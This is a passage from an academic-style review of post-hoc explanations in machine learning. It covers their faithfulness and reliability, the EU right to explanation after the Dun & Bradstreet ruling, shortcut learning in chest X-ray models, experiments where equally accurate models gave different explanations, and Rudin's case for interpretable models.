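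Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that an examiner with access to the model doesn't need explanations in these situations. An examiner who suspects discrimination can instead submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the decisions. With the source code and training data as well, the examiner could rule out a rigged explanation method, but would still have no basis for calling one reasonable choice of the method's settings correct and another incorrect.

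This argument is strong for examiners but weaker for p, who cannot query the classifier and may only want to know how to get the loan. A counterfactual is useful for that, and p can check it by meeting its terms and applying again, provided the lender has not changed its model. p has no similar way to check whether the lender chose its SHAP reference group fairly.

### What EU law requires

In 2022, Bordt, Finck and colleagues wrote that the EU's highest court would have to settle how far the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires explanations of automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her, by automated means, as not creditworthy enough. The agency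 gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal, and argued that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that the agency give the woman it had scored her data, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also list scores it calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. This list would be much like the sample Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor uses.

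The Court of Justice held that people subject to such decisions have a "genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The national court could accept a statement of how far changes in the personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual.

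The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful. The Austrian court had also asked whether the customer must receive enough information to check that the explanation is accurate, but the ruling does not require this. It also does not specify which changes to the data an explanation should mention, so the lender could truthfully tell p that an income above 0.5 would have led to approval, or give the much less helpful counterfactual at (0.85, 0.95).

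Under the ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. National law cannot set a general rule that denies access to trade secrets. The authority or court may see much more than the applicant does, but this disclosure is meant to balance the competing interests, not to test the explanation.

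### From the world to the model to the explanation

Researchers in medicine, physics and economics often explain a model to learn about what it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe this as a chain in which a model approximates some process in the world and an explanation approximates the model. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens. Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation do not together show how the process works, because neither reliability nor faithfulness is a test of that.

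Their first example is a set of networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

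A test at new hospitals would not catch a shortcut that works everywhere. Suppose sick patients always lie in a different position from healthy ones. A model that relies on position would then make the same predictions as one that relies on signs of the disease, however many X-rays researchers collected. One sick patient in a healthy patient's position would be enough to distinguish the models, but to get that case researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. To do either, they must already know something about the disease and how hospitals take X-rays.

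Oh and Jin's last case is a model that matches the process on every possible input. Two such models can calculate the same answers by different internal steps, and only one may resemble the process. This matters most for explanations of a network's inner workings. The gradients, anchors and counterfactuals in the lender example describe only how output varies with input, so they would be the same for both models. Even for a model that matches perfectly, they would not show what causes the outcome, just as a perfect diagnostic model responds to shadows on an X-ray, but removing a shadow from the image does not cure the patient.

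The same mistake is easy to make with the lender. A faithful explanation would show that more borrowing raises the score up to a credit use of 0.6, but that would not mean borrowing more makes anyone more likely to repay. People with moderate debts may tend to have steady jobs, which the lender does not record.

Oh and Jin accept a more modest use of explanations, which is to suggest how the process might work. These suggestions still need support from existing theory, similar systems that researchers already understand, or experiments. Building causal assumptions into the model does not remove this need, because those assumptions are claims about the world that also need justification.

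### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Accurate models can use their inputs differently, so a faithful explanation of one may not fit another. Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, tested this by changing only the distance that a classifier uses to compare people. They used MRI brain scans from 215 people with or without Alzheimer's disease, fMRI scans of brain activity from 871 people with or without autism, and EEG recordings of electrical activity from 65 people with or without Alzheimer's. For each person, they built a matrix of correlations between parts of the brain image (MRI), brain regions (fMRI) or recording channels (EEG).

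They compared these matrices using the Frobenius distance, which is the straight-line distance between two lists of matrix entries, and the trace distance, which breaks the difference between two matrices into independent directions and adds up its size along each one. For each distance, they trained a support vector machine, which classifies a new person by similarity to selected people in the training data. They then suppressed each part, region or channel in turn and ranked it by how much the classifier's score changed.

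| Measure | MRI | fMRI | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, Frobenius distance | 0.825 | 0.709 | 0.698 |
| AUC, trace distance | 0.826 | 0.718 | 0.688 |
| Overlap of the ten nearest neighbours | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Correlation of importance rankings | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of group-difference rankings | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random patient higher than a random healthy person. Overlap is the number of neighbours in both lists divided by the number in either, so 0.23 means the two lists of ten shared about four people. The last row ranks parts of the brain by how much their importance differed between patients and healthy people, which is what a medical researcher would probably look at.

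The MRI results are the clearest because the two classifiers had almost the same AUC and gave 95.3% of people the same label, but their group-difference rankings had a correlation of only 0.47. In the fMRI data, the labels agreed for only 86.7% of people, so some of the difference in explanations may reflect different decisions. The EEG rankings cover just 19 channels, so the margins of error are wide. Amoroso and colleagues acknowledge that the three datasets differ in sample size, noise and other respects, so comparisons between them cannot isolate a cause.

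The explanations did not always agree more when the distances did. When Amoroso and colleagues kept a random 10% of the fMRI regions, the correlation between the two sets of distances rose from 0.62 to 0.94, but the correlation between the importance rankings fell from 0.63 to 0.51. With those regions, the classifiers had an AUC below 0.6, little better than chance, so they had learned little that either explanation could describe.

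Bordt, Finck and colleagues saw similar effects in tabular data. A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions on a diabetes dataset, yet their SHAP values could differ clearly for a person who got the same prediction from both. On breast-cancer data, many counterfactuals for a linear model changed only one feature, while none did for a random forest with a similarly low error. As with classifiers that differ only away from the data, each explanation can be faithful to its own model, and the models' accuracy gives no reason to prefer one explanation as an account of the disease.

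### Whether to use post-hoc explanations at all

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes using models that people can read directly. Rudin argues that an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. It may also use different features from the model. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial score used in US bail and parole decisions, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. The linear model could still depend on race, because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

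Rudin's evidence that simpler models can replace complicated ones comes mainly from tables with meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Using fewer factors also leaves fewer chances for clerical mistakes. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of forms with 130 entries have at least one. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well.

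Rudin suspects that this is common, because many models can usually fit limited data with nearly the same accuracy, and a large and varied set of models probably includes a simple one. This variety makes explanations unreliable as evidence about the world, but it would also make them easier to avoid. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

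The argument is convincing for the lender, whose whole classifier fits on one line, but less so for photographs. There, Rudin could cite only early networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples and are about as accurate as ordinary networks. The claim that explanations must be wrong, like Rao's theorem, does not rule out a local explanation that is exact within its region.

Interpretable models can also fail the two further conditions. Rudin says COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, so a simple model that stays secret is no easier for outsiders to check. A published rule can still rely on a shortcut. Readers can see the shortcut more easily, but they need outside knowledge to recognise it as one.

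In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) want to keep post-hoc explanations but expect less from them. They compare an explanation to a statistic such as a mean, which reduces something complicated to a few numbers and is useful only to someone who knows what question it answers. Counterfactuals and anchors do well by this standard, but most attributions do badly because methods that are all meant to show which features are important give very different answers. They expect explanations to be useful mainly to experts, since even trained scientists often misread simpler statistics such as p-values. They also advise against using explanations to establish that a model is fair when direct measures of fairness exist, though an explanation may help an engineer find out why a model is unfair.

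In the chest X-ray study, for example, the saliency maps led the researchers to suspect a problem that later tests confirmed, so the maps were useful even though nobody had to take them on trust. The researchers could run these tests because they had the networks and a second source of images. Loan applicants usually have neither the model nor a second source of data, so someone with access to the model has to run the tests for them.
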